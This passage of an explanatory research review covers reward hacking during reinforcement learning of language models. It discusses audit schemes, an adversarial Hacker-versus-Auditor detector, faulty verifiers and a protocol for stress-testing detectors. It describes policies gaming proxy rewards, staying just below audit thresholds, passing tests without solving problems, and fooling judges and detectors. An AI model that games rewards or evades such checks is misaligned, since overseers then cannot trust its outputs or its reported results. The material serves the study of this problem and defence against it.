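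Rare audits also make the updates noisier. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at an audit frequency of 2% and −7.5 at 20%, so a few penalised responses dominated some updates. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem when noisy corrections reduced accuracy even though they were right on average.

The 2% audits halved the capture index, but the Gemma judges preferred the resulting policy barely more often than the one trained without audits. A developer who measured success with the same gold models used for the audits would have overestimated the benefit.

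### Targeted audits and the audit threshold

For the targeted audits, the team checked every response that the Qwen proxy scored higher than a Llama proxy by more than a fixed amount. They set this threshold to select 5% of the starting policy's responses. As the policy changed, the two proxies disagreed more often, and the rule selected 8.2% of responses, 64% more than planned. Random audits can't exceed the planned number of checks in this way. A developer could adjust the threshold to keep the number of checks constant, but some responses that the original rule would have selected would then go unchecked.

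Targeted audits raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand checks, and random audits at 5% raised it by 0.28 points. Targeted audits reached a win rate 2.3 points higher overall, but the interval for this difference runs from −1.0 to 5.3. Random audits at 20% added only 0.08 points per thousand checks. They used 2.4 times as many checks as the targeted audits and won fewer comparisons. The similar efficiency therefore applies only to the 5% setting, and the team did not test random audits at 8.2%.

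Targeting mattered far more in Li and colleagues' coding tasks than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues used GRPO, which limits penalties by dividing by the standard deviation, while Wang and colleagues used RLOO, which leaves penalties at full size. The tasks and rewards also differed.

The policy can also learn to keep disagreement just below a fixed threshold, much as tax claims tend to cluster just below the amount that triggers an audit. To check for this, the team fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of disagreement between the two proxies after step 100, leaving out a narrow window just below the threshold. They then compared the number of responses the curve predicted in that window with the actual number.

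Under targeted audits, the window contained 3.7% more responses than predicted, with an interval from 0.1% to 7.5%. Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference is 3.6 percentage points, but its interval, from −0.2 to 7.6, includes zero. This is weak evidence that the policy learned to stay below the threshold. If it did, the effect was small, because the share of responses above the threshold rose during training.

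Two common defences that use no gold reward did worse than training without audits. One was a length penalty, whose strength the team chose in 150-step pilots. It kept responses close to their original length of 240 tokens in the pilots, but by step 600 of the longer run they had shrunk to 152 tokens, and the win rate was 6.2 points lower than without audits.

The other defence rewarded each response with the lower of the Qwen and Llama proxies' scores. Responses grew to 728 tokens, compared with 424 without audits. The Gemma judges' win rate was 5.2 points lower than without audits, but the gold models' reward was slightly higher, so the two measures conflict on whether the defence helped. It was run with only two seeds, and the win rate differed by several points between them.

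### A detector trained against an exploiting policy

Wang and colleagues' audit rule stayed fixed while the policy learned. In contrast, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train the detector and an exploiting policy against each other. They call the exploiting policy the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations for a response and estimates the probability A that the response is genuine. The Hacker maximises

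proxy reward + 0.5 log A − 0.1 KL.

The logarithm is close to zero when the Auditor accepts a response. When A is 0.1, the Hacker loses 1.15 points.

The Auditor needs examples of both genuine responses and exploits. The genuine ones are responses that reviewers preferred, which the team checked against a ground-truth measure for each task. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring responses are simply good. The team therefore selects the most suspicious ones by their score

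S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the Hacker's response's lead in reward over the preferred response, divided by the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. C compares the directions in the reward model's activations from the rejected response to each of the other two. C is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's responses have rewards of 1, 3 and 6, G is 1.5. S is then 1.2 if C is 0.2, but only 0.15 if C is 0.9, because the Hacker's response then differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred one does.

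During training, the Auditor also learns from up to 1,000 older exploits that it had missed. Without them, it could learn to catch the Hacker's latest methods but forget how to catch earlier ones.

In a second stage, the team freezes the Auditor and trains a new policy on the gated reward

proxy reward × A^γ,

with γ set to 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. In a test on 1,000 responses with high proxy rewards, the average A was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, responses at these averages keep 79% and 4% of their rewards. Gating requires positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number raises it, so a developer may have to shift the scores first.

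The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem, and the last column gives the share of problems solved on held-out tests.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Average length in tokens | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
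| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Gating produced the least exploitation without reducing accuracy. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, so the exploit data alone does not account for the benefit. But code gaming was still nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

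Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen Auditor is safe to use in the second stage because ordinary training exploits it less strongly than the Hacker did. But the gated reward also rises with A, so the new policy benefits from getting past the Auditor too. A new attack on the frozen Auditor would test the argument directly.

The strength of an attack also depends on how the attacker's reward uses the detector. When the team trained the Hacker on the gated reward itself, the share of confirmed exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, and the final policy was more sycophantic. The gated reward is highest for responses that are both good and high-scoring, so it steered the Hacker towards ordinary good answers. A weak attack like this can make a detector look more robust than it is.

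### Exploits absent from the detector's training

The method's best test on unfamiliar exploits is to train the Auditor on one task and apply it to another. The detection metric is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The Auditor reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.84 on the task it was trained for. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, its AUC was still 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming reduced its AUC to between 0.55 and 0.62, barely better than guessing. The next table shows how the gated policies behaved.

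| Auditor trained on | Sycophantic answers | Average length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor, PPO alone | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Code gaming fell from 61.3% to 48.2% with an Auditor trained on sycophancy, but a KL penalty could account for the whole reduction, so the result may not show transfer. The baseline is PPO alone, while the second stage adds both the Auditor and the KL penalty. The starting rates match those of Llama 2 7B in the main results, where PPO with a KL penalty and no Auditor had a gaming rate of 47.9%.

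When trained on randomly chosen exploit examples, the Auditor for Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUC of only 0.58. Code gaming still fell to 39.6%, slightly below the 43.7% with a KL penalty alone. An improvement in the trained policy is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises a new kind of exploit.

Detection results also depend heavily on the test data. On high-reward responses, the reported error rates for code gaming were 5.6% false positives and 5.2% false negatives. Those rates imply an AUC of at least 0.944 × 0.948 = 0.89, so the AUC of 0.84 must come from different data. Exploits may be easier to recognise among high-reward responses than in the broader test.

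The Auditor also needs access to a fixed reward model's activations. Beigi and colleagues note that it may miss faults in the preference data and exploits that move in the same direction as genuine improvements.

### When the expensive check is wrong

These audits also depend on the expensive check being right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which depend at most on whether the response is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some other property of the response that a policy can learn to produce or avoid.

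One study trained two small language models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can check every answer exactly, and added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to use another format, so this error also mainly delayed learning.

Checks that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the check approved any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every response passed after about 50 of the 500 steps, and learning stalled. In other runs, the check approved any response containing a particular keyword. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that one keyword left accuracy at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate check, and another reduced it to 0.6%.

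The two keywords had such different effects because they were associated with different habits. The milder one usually appeared in a polite opening, which left the calculation intact. The more harmful one was typical of program code, and the model learned to write code-like text and invent the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure whether a feature such as a keyword is associated with better or worse responses using its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage under the true reward of responses that contain it. A common feature tends to cause collapse if its conditional advantage is negative and a plateau if it is positive. A rare feature with a negative conditional advantage usually disappears, because accurate rewards for other responses discourage it.

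A low error rate at the start doesn't guarantee a good result. When the approximate check tolerated errors on only one side of the right answer, it wrongly accepted fewer answers at first, but final accuracy was worse because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The same problem can make a correction backfire. In the earlier group of four hacks and four failures, each hack has an advantage of +0.94 before any audit. If the expensive check catches two of the hacks and the developer gives them the reflected penalty of −0.8, the mean reward falls to 0.2 and the standard deviation becomes 0.76. The two missed hacks then have an advantage of (1.2 − 0.2)/0.76 = +1.32, so the penalty has strengthened the reinforcement of the hacks that the expensive check accepts.

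Full test suites and strong judges can both be exploited. Gupta and Joshi report that, for 18.4% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, an attacker needed only one attempt to find a program that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. With repeated attempts, the share rose to 28.5%. They also describe policies that were trained with reasoning models as judges and whose responses fooled the stronger judge that supplied the gold scores.

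Not every weakness in a check leads to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies errors already present in a widely used set of programming tests, rather than errors added on purpose. Gupta and Joshi, summarising the evidence on such tests, report that the errors inflated training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, and that wrong approvals did not become more common over 800 steps.

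A check's error rate can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Suppose such a judge never rejects a correct response and rejects 10% of a policy's output. About 15% of the output is wrong if the judge catches 68% of wrong responses, but about 59% is wrong if it catches only 17%. The rejection rate can therefore stay constant while the policy's output gets much worse.

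Wrong rejections cause a different measurement problem. Moya and colleagues show that if the policy stops giving correct answers that the check rejects, total correctness can fall even while hacks become rarer and accepted correct responses become more common. For example, if accepted correct responses rise from 50% to 55% of all responses while rejected correct ones fall from 20% to 10%, total correctness drops from 70% to 65%.

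Occasionally using an accurate check helps more with a plateau than with a collapse. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact check at every tenth step and the faulty one otherwise, runs that would have stalled mostly recovered. Preventing collapse required the exact check at every second step. Even then, the responses usually kept the rewarded keyword alongside correct reasoning. A developer who stops using the accurate check after accuracy recovers may therefore leave the policy with a behaviour that the faulty check still rewards.

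### A test protocol for detectors

A developer can test a detector before relying on it in five steps:

1. Sort known hacks by how they obtain the reward, such as by exploiting length, inventing details or tampering with tests. Train the detector on all types but one, test it on the missing type, and repeat this for each type. A random split would put examples of every type in both sets.
2. Set the alarm threshold on verified genuine responses to give a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 1%. Confirming a rate below 1% takes about 300 fresh genuine responses without a single alarm.
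3. Test the detector on an ordinary run, on a run where its output affects the reward, and on an attack that rewards both a high proxy reward and a low alarm score.
4. Make the optimisation stronger than planned, with more steps, a weaker KL penalty and larger values of n in best-of-n.
5. Judge the results with an evaluator that never helped train the policy or the detector, set a threshold or choose a checkpoint, and have people review some of its verdicts.

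Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to start attacking the detector. The developer draws many responses to each prompt, discards those that set off an alarm and keeps the remaining response with the highest proxy reward. If the share of hacks among the kept responses rises with n, stronger optimisation is selecting hacks that the detector misses. The absence of a rise is weaker evidence that the detector is robust, because reinforcement learning can produce responses that the original policy almost never writes.

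Short tests can also miss exploitation that starts late. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies began to exploit six of the eight deliberately added judge biases after 68 to 478 steps, and did not exploit the other two. A test of 100 steps would have missed some of these weaknesses.

The main result to report is the share of hacks missed at the chosen false-alarm rate, separately for each type of hack and strength of optimisation. An AUC can make a detector look much better than it would be in use. The table converts three AUC values from the range in Beigi and colleagues' tests, assuming that alarm scores for genuine responses and hacks are normally distributed with equal variance.

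| AUC | Hacks missed at 5% false alarms | Hacks missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 59% | 82% |
| 0.77 | 73% | 90% |
| 0.58 | 91% | 98% |

Measuring missed hacks requires checking responses the detector did not flag. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 responses, and the independent evaluator confirms 400 of them as hacks. The evaluator also finds 6 hacks in a random sample of 300 from the other 9,500, which suggests about 190 missed hacks. The detector missed about 190 of roughly 590 hacks, or 32%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only six hacks.

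The developer also needs to remeasure the false-alarm rate on the trained policy's genuine responses, because these change during training too. If the old threshold now flags 4% of them instead of 1%, the developer should raise the threshold until it flags 1% again before comparing the share of missed hacks with the earlier figure.

A detector retrained on the hacks it missed also needs to be tested against a new attack. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, training a judge on inputs that had fooled it reduced the average number of wrong approvals during reinforcement learning from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found inputs that made the retrained judges approve wrong answers 8.75% to 31% of the time.
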